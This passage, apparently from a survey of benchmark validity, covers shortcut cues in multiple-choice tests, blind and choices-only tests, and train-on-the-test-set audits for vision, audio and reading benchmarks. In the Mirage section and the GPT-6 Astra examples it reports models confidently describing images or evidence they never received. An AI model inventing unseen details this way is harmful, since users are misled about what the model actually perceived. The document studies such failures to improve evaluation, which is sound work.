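| Immunopharmacology, four options | 489 | 25.0% | 27.4% |
| SciQ, four options | 939 | 25.0% | 34.0% |

The gain of 9.0 points on SciQ is far too large to be luck. The gain on the four-option biopsychology questions is more than twice the typical chance fluctuation, but random guessing could easily produce the other two gains. A more sensitive comparison, based on the key's average share of the passages, gives evidence that the key was more prevalent in every set except the three-option one. SciQ may have the strongest cue because non-experts wrote many of its distractors.

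Including the stem in the search raises the score on SciQ to 68.7%, but this isn't a shortcut, because the stem is supposed to indicate the correct answer.

The cue also depends on which collection of text is used. Zotos and colleagues found it with Wikipedia and with a few thousand textbook passages, but not consistently with BEIR, a collection of 50 million passages that includes news, forum posts and financial articles. They suggest that BEIR has too little specialized material. Someone checking a benchmark with the wrong collection could therefore miss the cue.

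Who writes the distractors matters even more. Choosing the most prevalent option on SciQ scored 39.0% when the 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote new distractors, 20.4% when Gemma 4 31B wrote them, and 19.4% when GPT-OSS-120B did. The last two scores are below random guessing, so a solver would do better to avoid the most prevalent option in those versions. A rule learned from one writer's questions can therefore fail on another's.

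The method may not measure familiarity in the ordinary sense. Zotos and colleagues showed 106 people the options without the stem and asked which term the most people would recognize. For example, "cone" is more recognizable than "fovea" or "choroid", which are also parts of the eye, because people know traffic cones. The terms people picked were no more prevalent in Wikipedia than the other options, and in some question sets they were less prevalent. The researchers suggest that people rarely write down what everyone knows. Prevalence measured without the stem also didn't correlate significantly with how many students answered the university questions correctly.

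Another possible explanation is that the search query, which combines all the options, may retrieve passages about whatever they have in common. If a writer creates distractors by varying the key, the key will tend to resemble the other options most, so more of the passages will tend to match it even if it isn't a more common idea. That would still be a cue, but replacing a famous key with a less famous one wouldn't remove it.

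The results show that a solver could gain points by choosing the most prevalent option, but they don't show that language models do this. Models don't always produce the most common word when they have a free choice. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers in categories such as vegetables. In only 14 of 96 categories, the most popular answer was also the most common word among those given. "Potato" is more common in English than "carrot", but it made up only 4 of 828 vegetable answers. Frequency did have some influence, with an average correlation of 0.30 between how common a word is and how often models chose it. Choosing among printed options is a different task, so the study doesn't rule out that models use the shortcut, but it makes a simple preference for common words less likely.

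### Do rare words in the stem predict the answer?

No published study appears to have tested whether word frequency in a question's stem, such as its share of rare words, predicts which option is correct in an ordinary multiple-choice benchmark. Pacchiardi and colleagues used similar measures, of readability and vocabulary, but these don't record how common each word is in the language.

The closest evidence comes from natural language inference, where a model must decide whether a hypothesis follows from a premise. If Ana sprinted to the bus, she ran to the bus, but the reverse needn't be true. Specific words such as "sprint" are usually rarer than general ones such as "run". A solver can therefore do fairly well by answering that the hypothesis follows whenever its verb is more common than the premise's. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) calls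 this the relative frequency bias and argues that language models rely on it.

*LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) measures the bias with wordfreq, by subtracting the average frequency of the premise's verbs from that of the hypothesis's verbs. A positive difference suggests the answer is "follows". Frequency can therefore be linked to a label, but here the cue comes from comparing two texts. It also reflects a feature of language, since general words are more common than specific ones. There is no similar reason for a stem with rare words to have the answer "yes" in a benchmark of medical or legal questions. If such a link exists there, it probably comes from how people collected the questions.

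A proper test would apply a rare-word audit, with its controls for subject, source and length, to a benchmark with fixed labels, such as "yes" and "no". To see what chance alone could produce, researchers could shuffle the answers among questions on the same subject several thousand times, repeating the analysis after each shuffle. The benchmark would need about 400 "yes" and 400 "no" questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a standardized difference of 0.2, and about 1,600 of each for a difference of 0.1.

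When the options change from question to question, the rarity of the stem's words can't identify the key by itself, but it might when compared with the rarity of the words in each option. A writer may take the stem and the key from the same technical sentence and then invent distractors in plainer words. Researchers could check for this by comparing the mean Zipf frequency of the stem with that of each option. If the option closest to the stem is the key much more than 25% of the time in a four-option benchmark, matching the level of vocabulary is a usable cue.

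Even if word frequency predicts the right answer, a model may not use that link and may just make more mistakes on rare words. Researchers could test this by rewriting yes-or-no questions in rarer words without changing their meaning, then measuring accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer is yes and those whose correct answer is no. The figures below are invented to show what each explanation predicts.

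| Wording | Accuracy when the answer is "yes" | Accuracy when the answer is "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Common words | 80% | 80% |
| Rare words, if they only make reading harder | 72% | 72% |
| Rare words, if the model treats them as a sign of "yes" | 88% | 72% |

If rare words only make reading harder, accuracy should fall whether the right answer is "yes" or "no". If the model treats rare words as a sign of "yes", it will say "yes" more often, which raises accuracy on the half of the questions where "yes" is right and lowers it on the other half. Overall accuracy might not change, because gains and losses of the same size would cancel out.

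A model that answers "yes" whenever a question is too hard for it would produce a similar pattern without having learned any link between rare words and the correct answer. To rule this out, researchers could train two copies of the same model, one on questions where rare words go with "yes" and the other on questions where they go with "no". If the copies respond to rare wording in opposite ways, they have learned to use it as a cue.

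## Can models answer when the image, passage or question is removed?

In a *partial-input test*, researchers remove part of each item, give a model the rest, and measure how often it still picks the correct answer. Searching the text for words that predict the answer finds only the cues that someone thinks to look for, whereas this test detects any cue the model can use. It doesn't show which cue the model used.

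| Test | What the model receives | What a high score can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Blind test (no evidence) | Stem and options | The text gives away the answer, or general knowledge is enough |
| Choices-only test | Options | The key stands out, or the model has guessed the missing question |
| Stem without options | Stem | The model can produce the answer without help from the options |

The writer of a knowledge question wants models to score high from the stem alone, so for these questions the warning sign is a steep drop in score when the options are removed.

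Running more than one test helps locate a cue. If a model does well with the stem and options but falls to chance with the options alone, it needs something in the stem. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, use four conditions: image and text, image only, text only, and neither. They also had people label 3,000 items from three benchmarks according to whether the image was enough, the text was enough, either was enough, or both were needed. These labels may not match what a model needs. For example, a photo may clearly show the color of a sidewalk, but the stem and options can favor "gray" so strongly that a model can answer without the photo.

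### Blind gap and visual gain

Korkut, Bravo Sarmiento and colleagues (2026), in *From Accuracy to Visual Dependence*, tested four sets of questions about videos of traffic accidents. They used two measures:

Blind gap = accuracy without the video − chance level

Visual gain = accuracy with the video − accuracy without it

The chance level is 1/K for a question with K options. The blind gap shows how much the text gives away, and the visual gain shows how much the video adds. Here are the averages of four vision-language models (models that take both pictures and text) on two of the benchmarks:

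| | MM-AU | SUTD-TrafficQA |
|---|---|---|
| Options | 5 | 4 |
| Chance level | 20% | 25% |
| Accuracy without video | 53.25% | 30.89% |
| Accuracy with video | 48.64% | 42.71% |
| Blind gap | 53.25 − 20 = 33.25 | 30.89 − 25 = 5.89 |
| Visual gain | 48.64 − 53.25 = −4.61 | 42.71 − 30.89 = 11.82 |

Showing these models the MM-AU videos lowered their accuracy, so the fact that they scored higher with video on MM-AU than on SUTD-TrafficQA doesn't show that they understand MM-AU's videos better. Qwen 2.5 14B, a language model that can't process video, scored 51.45% on MM-AU, more than any of the four vision-language models scored with the video. Giving one of those four 64 and then 256 frames from each video, instead of the usual 16, lowered its accuracy further, even though more frames should have made it less likely to miss the important moment.

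Every question in MM-AU has the same stem, "What is the cause of the accident?", so the cue that gives away the answers must be in the options. Korkut and colleagues found one answer phrasing that was correct 234 times. In a question where a distractor had a very similar structure, every model working without the video chose that distractor.

A benchmark can also have both a large blind gap and a large visual gain. On VRU-Accident, which covers accidents involving pedestrians and cyclists, the blind gap averaged 21.9 points and the visual gain 15.7. The video clearly helps, but the text also gives away a lot. Three popular general video benchmarks (LongVideoBench, Video-MME and MLVU) also combined large visual gains with blind gaps of 14 to 22 points. All the vision-language models were small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, so larger models could have larger gaps, larger gains or both.

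### Chance, luck and refusals

An accurate blind gap depends on subtracting the correct chance level. When questions have different numbers of options, the chance level is the average of 1/K across the questions, where K is the number of options in each question. If half the questions have 2 options and half have 10, the chance level is 30%. Dividing 1 by the average number of options would give 1/6, or 17%, and make random guessing look like a leak.

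Uneven answer letters cause a similar error. If B is the key in 35% of a benchmark's four-option questions, a model that always picks B scores ten points above chance without using the wording. Researchers can shuffle the options or compare the model with a *majority baseline*, which always gives the most common letter. They also need a baseline for options that recur across questions. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) includes one that ignores the question and picks whichever option was most often correct in the training data, which scored about 28%. As a control for the opposite mistake, the study also pairs each question with the options from a different question. A model that depends on reading the question should then fall to chance.

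Two-way questions are easy to get right by luck. Repeating the test helps, because someone flipping a coin would answer a yes-or-no question correctly three times in a row only one time in eight. But repetition won't expose a model that answers "yes" whenever it is unsure, because it will give the same answer all three times. That bias can be detected by measuring the model's accuracy on questions where the answer is "no".

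Sampling error matters most for small benchmarks. The usual 95% margin for an accuracy p on n questions is:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The margin of error is at most about 1.6 points with 3,842 questions and 4.7 points with 430, so a blind gap of 4 points on the smaller set could easily be luck.

The hardest problem is that a model may refuse to answer because the image is missing. If researchers count refusals as mistakes, a model that refuses half the questions and gets half of the others right will score 25%. That equals chance on a four-option benchmark, so the blind gap is zero even though the text was giving answers away. Researchers can instruct the model to choose an option, or give each unusable answer the credit a random guess would earn.

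This problem may grow as developers train models to decline to answer when they can't see the image. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) gave models questions with a black image, a wrong image of the same kind, or an unrelated image. Before training, the models answered as if they had valid evidence in 45% to 88% of these cases. After training, they did so in 3% to 18%. That is better for users, but such a model would be a poor subject for a blind test, because it would decline to answer even when the question still contained a cue that other models could use.

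### Images: the *Mirage* study

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, ran blind tests on four leading models of the time: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Of the six benchmarks they used, VQA-RAD covers radiology images, MicroVQA covers microscope images and MedXpertQA-MM covers medical cases. MMMU-Pro covers university subjects, and Video-MMMU and Video-MME test video understanding. The team used the same prompts with and without the images, so the models were still told to base their answers on an image and, for most of the benchmarks, were required to choose an option.

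The researchers defined a *mirage score*:

Mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images × 100%

On average, each model kept 70% to 80% of its accuracy without the images. The figure ranged from 60% to 99% across benchmarks, with the medical benchmarks at the high end. Asadi and colleagues suggest that medical questions are easier to answer without images because medicine depends so much on statistics. A model can often guess the diagnosis from which diseases are common in which patients.

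These percentages overstate how much the text gives away, because they include what a model would get by guessing. VQA-RAD's 430 test questions are all yes-or-no. A model that scored 70% with the images and flipped a coin without them would have a mirage score of 71%, although the text had given it nothing. It is fairer to subtract the chance level from both accuracies before dividing. Asadi and colleagues published enough counts to do this for three models and three benchmarks:

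| Benchmark | Model | With images | Without images | Mirage score | Share kept above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 25% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
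| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 73% | 57% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 55% | 35% |

Even after the correction, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept around half of their advantage over guessing without the images, which is far too much for tests of vision. Gemini 3 Pro kept only a quarter to a third. It may have relied more on the images, or it may have more often detected that they were missing and given no answer.

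The counts also don't fully support two of the study's broader claims. Asadi and colleagues report that, in every pairing of a model with a benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the amount the images added. That would put every mirage score above 50%, but two of Gemini 3 Pro's scores are below it. The counts come from a later part of the study, so they may reflect a different run. The average mirage score of these three models is 63% or 64% on each of the three benchmarks, medical or not. The higher mirage score reported for medicine may therefore come partly from VQA-RAD, which has a 50% chance level.

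Models rarely signaled that anything was wrong. In a separate test, the researchers asked 200 questions about images that didn't exist. On average, models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. When the prompt included a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models described such details 90% to 100% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro reported 98 people in a missing photo of a crowd. Asked about the same missing microscope slide, GPT-5 identified kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified heart muscle. Because a model's explanation can describe in detail an image the model never received, reading explanations can't replace a blind test.

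The wording of the prompt also changed the result. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks. They argue that a model behaving as if it can see uses hidden patterns in the benchmark that it doesn't use when told to guess. That is possible, but mentioning the missing image could also just make the model more cautious. Either way, a blind test that mentions it may underestimate how much the text gives away.

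Some of the blind accuracy may not come from the wording. Naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM. The name contains no information about any particular question, so the model had probably learned something about these benchmarks during training, such as their typical answers or even some of the questions.

The medical questions in the *MedQA-MM* study, described earlier, gave a similar result, but other kinds of question depend much more on the image. Ahmed and colleagues tested five commercial models on ten kinds of material, including chest X-rays, documents, signs and video frames. Adding the image raised accuracy by 1 point for one kind and by 77 points for another. For 46.1% of the questions, at least one of the five models answered correctly without the image. This is a lenient count, since one lucky answer is enough.

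### Recordings and reading passages

Audio benchmarks have the same weakness. In *All That Glitters Is Not Audio*, Foo, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models that can process sound, as well as the language model each was built from, which had no audio training. Earlier researchers had replaced recordings with silence, but silence can itself change a model's answers, so Foo and colleagues supplied no audio.

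| | MMAU | MMAR | MMAU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the recording | 68.6% | 56.5% | 50.0% |
| Without the recording | 44.6% | 34.2% | 36.0% |
| Original language model, text only | 37.4% | 30.4% | 29.5% |
| Chance level | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| Share of accuracy kept | 65% | 60% | 72% |
| Share kept above chance | 45% | 29% | 42% |

Foo and colleagues emphasize that the models kept 60% to 72% of their accuracy. The last row, calculated from their averages, again shows a smaller but still substantial leak. The two measures differ most for models that guess poorly. Without the recordings, DeSTA-2.5 scored 28.1% on MMAU, just 3 points above chance, but by the first measure it kept 43% of its accuracy.

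One MMAU question gives away its answer in the stem, which asks the model to "identify the source of the moo sound". The writer had to refer to the sound somehow, and the natural word for it identifies the animal.

Without a recording, most of the audio models did better than the language models they were built from. Training on audio questions seems to have made them better at answering such questions from the text alone. On MMAU-Pro, including the recording added 24.7 points for questions about speech but only 2.9 for questions about sounds other than speech and music.

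The researchers also cut each recording into two to five pieces and tested the models on one piece at a time. Of the questions that a model could answer only with audio, 3.0% to 4.2% counted as requiring the whole recording. But a question counted as needing only a fragment if the model answered correctly from any single piece. A model guessing at random among four options would get at least one of five pieces right 76% of the time, so the share that needs the whole recording could be much higher.

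Researchers had found the same problem in reading tests some years earlier. In *"World Knowledge" in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension*, Liusie, Raina and Gales (2023) trained models to answer four-option questions about passages the models never saw.

| Benchmark | With the passage | Without the passage |
|---|---|---|
| RACE++ (English exams for Chinese high-school students) | 85% | 57% |
| CosmosQA (commonsense reading) | 84% | 69% |
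| ReClor (graduate-level logic) | 70% | 52% |

These models had been trained on thousands of questions from the same benchmark, so they could learn its patterns as well as use general knowledge. Those patterns can't explain everything, since the model trained on RACE++ without passages also scored 54% on CosmosQA, a different benchmark. In one question, the stem is "Mina's sister's name is", and general knowledge is enough to rule out the options that are traditionally male names.

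To find such questions automatically, Liusie and colleagues calculated the *effective number of options*. This measures how many options the model is still choosing between after reading the question without the passage:

N = 2^H, where H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability the model gives to each option. N is 1 if the model puts all the probability on one option, 2 if it splits it equally between two, and 4 if it splits it equally among all four. A question with a low N may not require the passage.

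Three graduate students then answered some of the questions without the passages. They got 92% right on the 100 questions where the model was most certain and 32% on the 100 where it was least certain, so the flagged questions were easy for people to answer without reading too. When the students read the passages, their accuracy rose by about 70 percentage points on the questions where the passage reduced the model's uncertainty most, and by less than 25 where it reduced it least.

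### A test that GPT-6 Astra couldn't pass blind

A blind test can also show that a benchmark is sound. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents 522 tasks about things people work out at a glance from a photo or video, such as whether a car will fit into a gap. A model answers in its own words rather than choosing from options, and a second model checks the answer against a list of requirements. People scored 93.1%, and GPT-6 Astra, the best of 25 models, scored 53.6%.

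Without the photos and videos, GPT-6 Astra scored 6.6%. It attempted each of the 522 tasks three times and passed 67 at least once, but only 4 on all three attempts. Someone flipping a coin on 77 yes-or-no questions would, on average, get about 67 right at least once in three attempts and about 10 right every time, so GPT-6 Astra's successes were, if anything, less consistent than coin flips.

Guo and colleagues describe four tasks that the model passed blind on the first attempt and failed on at least one of the others:

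- Did the person in a rowboat pass in front of or behind another boat? The model said "behind", gave no reason, and changed its answer on the other two attempts.
- Could a seated musician reach out and touch the director? It said no, because the director was too far away, which it had no way of knowing.
- On which side of a player did the puck pass? It said the left, which was correct. With the media available, it got this wrong all three times.
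- What process created the muddy channel that rescue workers were clearing? It said a flash flood or mudflow, and invented uprooted trees and broken logs as evidence.

The first three questions have two options each, and the model got them right by luck. The last has a cue in its stem. "Muddy channel" and "rescue workers" leave few plausible causes, so the description of the scene nearly gives away the answer.

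The contrast with *Mirage* is partly due to the method. *Mirage* mostly required the models to choose an option, while Guo and colleagues' prompt told GPT-6 Astra not to guess if it lacked information, so it may have refused some questions that it could have answered from the wording. Their questions also had no answer options, and guessing rarely works when the answer is a sentence. The 6.6% result shows that this benchmark gives away little under these conditions, but a multiple-choice version of the same tasks could give away more.

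### The options without the stem

Removing the question as well leaves a model with only the answer choices. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, were the first to show that language models can do well at this with only a few examples in the prompt and no special training. They tested Llama 2, Falcon, Mixtral and Phi-2 on ARC (school science), MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) and HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short description. The model beat the majority baseline in 11 of the 12 combinations. The biggest lead was 33 points, for Llama 2 on HellaSwag, where it scored 58.5%. People wrote HellaSwag's correct answers and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so the correct answers may have stood out by their style.

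Balepur and colleagues ran three further experiments to look for an explanation. One tested whether the models had memorized the answers. The researchers restored the stem but made the options useless, for example by leaving them blank or replacing all four with the correct answer. A model could do well only by remembering the correct letter, and the models almost never beat the majority baseline. This doesn't rule out other kinds of memory, such as remembering an answer's wording.

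Next, they showed the models one option at a time and asked whether it was correct. A model that accepted the key and one distractor earned half a point, since it would have had to guess between them. On ARC and MMLU, the models did worse this way than when they saw all four options together, so they must have been comparing the options, not just looking for words that tend to appear in correct answers. For instance, a model might choose the only even number among odd ones.

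Finally, they asked each model to guess the missing question and then answer it. This worked about as well as choosing directly from the options. The researchers examined 43 ARC items for which Llama 2 had picked the correct answer and written a question that one of the options could answer. In 42% of these items, Llama 2's question meant the same as the original.

The follow-up study, *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, repeated the test with 12 newer models, including ones that reason step by step before answering. It used 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, a graduate-level benchmark. Every model scored well above chance when shown only the options, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Reasoning doesn't seem to make models much better at answering from the options alone. It improved accuracy on complete questions in 25 of 36 combinations of model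 and benchmark, but choices-only accuracy in just 15. Giving GPT-5 mini more time to reason also helped only slightly.

In their written reasoning, the models recalled facts about the options, eliminated false options, looked for patterns, and often guessed the missing question. The guessed question matched the original 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU when the model chose the right answer, but only 9% and 13% when it chose a wrong one. Some of the questions may have been in the training data, although no guess matched the original word for word.

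Other successes were much less impressive. One ARC question asks what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction (one that gives off heat), and offers a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without the stem, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the car engine, explaining that it was the only option not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle. A model's written reasoning isn't always a reliable record of how it reached its answer, but here the change in answer confirmed the explanation.

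Tests like these, which prompt a model without training it, set only a lower limit on how much the options give away. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* reports that Qwen3-4B, a small model, scored 23% on MMLU-Pro when prompted with only the options, and scored higher after training on options alone.

WGU Labs also tested people, giving 12 technology students 20 questions each on either nursing or elementary education, with the stem removed from half of the questions. Every question had three options, so random guessing would get 33.3% right on average. Across all 240 answers, with and without stems, the students got 67.1% right (75.8% in education and 58.3% in nursing). In one nursing question, the options were fixed mindset, growth mindset and reflective practice. The first two are obvious opposites, which suggests that one of them is the answer.

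Because hiding the stem made little difference, WGU Labs blamed the options. But with about 120 answers in each condition, the margin of error on the difference is at least 12 points, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of the stem. Some students also weren't complete beginners, since self-ratings of their knowledge of education went as high as 8 out of 10. WGU Labs presents the experiment as a small proof of concept and didn't test for statistical significance.

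### The stem without the options

Removing the options and keeping the stem tests how much the options help. Nananukul and Kejriwal tested 14 models this way on 2,576 medical questions in *From Small to Large* (2026). Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether each written answer matched the key. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% with the options to 50.9% without them.

Guessing explains part of the fall. If a model knew 50.9% of the answers and guessed at random among four options on the rest, it would score about 63% (50.9 + 49.1/4), which leaves roughly 19 points unexplained. Cues in the options may account for some of those points, but options also help for other reasons. It is easier to recognize the name of a disease than to recall it, and a doctor with partial knowledge can legitimately eliminate wrong options. The options also show what kind of answer is expected. Without them,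 a stem such as "Which of the following is true of this condition?" has many correct answers, and the judge would accept only one.

Nananukul and Kejriwal also gave the models just the options and asked them to reconstruct the question. The strongest models succeeded about a quarter of the time. The researchers treat a successful reconstruction as a rough sign that the model has seen the question before, though distinctive options can also reveal the question. The models' accuracy didn't drop on the questions they couldn't reconstruct, which suggests that their high scores didn't depend on remembering questions.

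## What can a text-only model learn from a benchmark's own patterns?

VSI-Bench, a benchmark about videos of indoor scenes, has 565 questions that ask how many chairs, tables or other objects a room contains. The answer to more than half of them is 2, so someone who had looked through a few dozen answers could do well without seeing the videos by always saying 2. *ReVSI* (2026), which presents a rebuilt version of the benchmark, reports that this strategy scores 62%. The score is higher than the share of 2s because near misses earn partial credit. For example, a guess of 2 earns 0.4 of a point when the answer is 3.

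A blind test that only prompts a model can easily miss a cue like this. The model is given one question at a time, without the answers to the others, so it can't detect that this benchmark's answers are skewed toward 2.

*Beyond 3D VQAs* (2026) tested how much such information can help by averaging the object and room sizes in VSI-Bench's answers and adding the averages to the prompts of a video model, which still received the videos. The model's score rose from 47% to 64% on object sizes and from 24% to 38% on room sizes. On distances between objects it rose from 14% to 61%, even though average sizes don't directly reveal distances. The averages may have helped mainly by showing the model roughly what scale to answer in. Without them, the model did worse on distances than always giving the most common answer, which scores 32%.

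Researchers usually don't know in advance which averages would help, but they can train a model to learn the patterns from a benchmark's questions and answers, without the images.

### The Test-set Stress-Test

Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, recommend that designers do this before they release a benchmark. Most newer benchmarks for vision-language models have no separate training questions, so the method uses the test questions themselves:

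1. Divide the questions at random into five groups, called *folds*.
2. Train a text-only language model on the questions, options and correct answers in four of the folds.
3. Score the trained model on the fifth fold, which it hasn't seen.
4. Start again from the original model and hold out a different fold, until every fold has had a turn.

VSI-Bench has 5,130 questions, so each round trains the model on about 4,100 and tests it on the other 1,026. Brown and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B with LoRA, a low-compute method that adds a small number of new weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. All five rounds took about 36 minutes on one high-end graphics chip.

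Every question ends up with a score from a model that didn't train on it, which Brown and colleagues call the question's *bias score*, s(x). For a multiple-choice question, it is the probability that the model gives to the correct option. For a question with a numerical answer, it is the partial credit that the model's number earns. To separate what the model learned from what it already knew, they subtract the original model's score:

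Gain = average s(x) after training − average score of the same model before training

Suppose the original model gives the correct option of one question a probability of 0.25, and the trained model gives it 0.70. The bias score is 0.70, and most of it comes from patterns the model learned from the other questions. On a second question, the probability rises from 0.80 to 0.85. Its bias score is higher, but nearly all of it comes from general knowledge. Both questions are poor tests of vision, but only the first is evidence of a pattern in the benchmark.

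### How much the training added

The table shows average scores. Its last column gives the accuracy of GPT-4o, a much stronger model from 2024, when prompted without the image. Accuracy isn't directly comparable with the scores in the other columns, which use probabilities.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain | GPT-4o, no image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench, all questions | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 | – |
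| VSI-Bench, numerical | 24.0 | 46.0 | +21.9 | – |
| VSI-Bench, multiple-choice | 25.5 | 39.1 | +13.6 | 34.0 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 | 44.8 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 | – |
| Video-MME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 | 46.6 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 | 52.3 |

VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, the two benchmarks with large gains, consist mostly of questions that a program generated from templates. CV-Bench asks about objects in single images, such as which of two is closer to the camera. When one of the two is a pile of books, the books are closer in 60 of 64 questions. A bookcase is never the closer object in its 42 questions. A model that has seen enough of these answers can choose the books or reject the bookcase without the image.

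MMMU, a set of university-level questions, shows the opposite combination. Training on its text added nothing, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions correctly without the image, probably by using knowledge from its original training. Balancing the answers would therefore do little to fix MMMU. Its designers would have to replace the questions that an educated reader can answer from the text.

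MMStar is the most useful comparison. Its designers wanted questions that require the image, so they discarded those that language models had answered correctly without it. Before training, Qwen2-7B scored 24.2 on MMStar and 25.5 on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, both close to chance. Prompting the model without visual input would therefore make the two benchmarks look equally sound. But training raised its score by 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on VSI-Bench.

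These figures come from a revised version of the study. The project page for *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* still lists the original, much larger gains: 31.4 points on VSI-Bench, 33.3 on CV-Bench and 8.6 on MMMU. The ranking of the benchmarks is similar in both versions, but any quoted gain of "over 30 points" comes from the older results.

The CV-Bench figure is also less stable than the others. Repeated runs gave gains of 13 to 18 points, while repeated runs on VSI-Bench differed by only a few tenths of a point. The CV-Bench gain also depends on how answers are scored. Before training, Qwen2-7B often began its answer with a word instead of an option letter, and Brown and colleagues gave those answers the credit a random guess would earn. Marking them wrong would have raised the gain to 18.4 points, but part of it would only have reflected learning to answer with a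 letter.

### Which patterns does the model use?

A gain doesn't show what the language model learned, so Brown and colleagues also ran the test with a *random forest*, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. A random forest can't read the question, so researchers have to supply it with features, such as which object the question names and the average size of that kind of object in the training folds. But it trains in seconds on an ordinary processor, and its *feature importances* show how much each feature contributed to its predictions.

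On VSI-Bench's questions about object size, the forest scored 61.4%, compared with 29.9% for always giving the most common answer. One of its six features, the average size of the object's category (on a logarithmic scale), had an importance of 0.968 out of 1, so the forest was giving the typical size of each kind of object. This works well for dishwashers, which average 90 cm in the benchmark with a standard deviation of 3 cm, but badly for radiators, which average 146 cm with a standard deviation of 110 cm. A benchmark designer can respond by removing the questions about dishwashers or adding dishwashers of unusual sizes.

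The random forest scored 43.0% across all of VSI-Bench, compared with 34.0% for always giving the most common answers. On CV-Bench, it scored 56.1%, compared with 41.8% for guessing.

It is easy to leak the answer into the features by accident. For a question that asks which of four objects is nearest to the bed, a feature can record how often each object was the correct answer in the training folds. It must not record that count for the correct object alone, because picking out that object in a held-out question requires knowing the answer. Brown and colleagues suggest checking for leaks by shuffling the answers in the held-out fold and confirming that none of that fold's features change.

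The forest and the language model often disagreed about which questions were suspect. In one comparison, only 68 questions were in both the language model's top 200 and the forest's top 1,000, when about 39 would have been by chance. This may be partly because the researchers ranked the language model's questions by gain and the forest's by bias score. Still, the forest's importances only show which features the forest relied on, and a language model may reach a similar total in other ways.

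### Shared scenes and small tests

Random folds can make a benchmark look more predictable than it is. VSI-Bench asks several questions about each video, so a training question may reveal that the clock appears after the sofa, and a held-out question may ask about the order of objects in the same video. The model then answers from information about that scene rather than from a general pattern. To prevent this, Brown and colleagues repeated the test with all questions about a scene in the same fold. The forest's score fell from 43.0% to 38.8%, mostly because of questions about order. The language model's gain fell only from 17.9 points to 17.0, so shared scenes explain little of it.

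A small test gives the model less to learn from. Brown and colleagues used 847 multiple-choice questions from MMMU, spread across many academic subjects. That leaves about 680 for training in each round, compared with 4,100 for VSI-Bench, so some of the difference in gains could come from the size of the test. Training on an equally small sample of VSI-Bench would show how much. Brown and colleagues describe a low gain as only a lower bound, since a stronger model might find patterns that Qwen2-7B missed.

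A more basic objection is that the trained model has seen thousands of the test's correct answers. A model under evaluation shouldn't have seen them, so 42.7 doesn't predict what an ordinary model would score on VSI-Bench without the videos.

### Learning the patterns without the test answers

A model can pick up the same patterns legitimately if its developer trains it on similar questions. Brown and colleagues used VSI-Bench's templates to generate 10,000 questions about different rooms, then trained the video model LLaVA-Video-7B on them. Its score on VSI-Bench rose from 36.7 to 57.1 with the videos and from 25.9 to 44.7 without them. The model gained almost as much without the videos as with them, so a developer who looked only at the scores with video might credit the 20-point improvement to better spatial reasoning.

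The ReXVQA benchmark has about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays, most of them for training. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on the training questions without the X-rays. On the held-out test, it beat every leading image-reading model they compared it with, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The model was first released a year before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have memorized the test. It may have learned some real medicine, such as which findings are common, but a test of X-ray reading shouldn't give so much credit for that.

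*ReVSI* provides evidence that models trained for spatial reasoning rely on learned patterns even when they have a video. The researchers removed every frame that showed the object being counted, so the correct count was always zero. People got all 997 questions right, and GPT-5.2 got 74.0%. Six models with specialized spatial training got between 0% and 8.1%. One of them, VST-7B, scored 1.1%, while the general model it was built from scored 55.8%. Its extra training seems to have taught it that the answer is never zero, as is the case in VSI-Bench.

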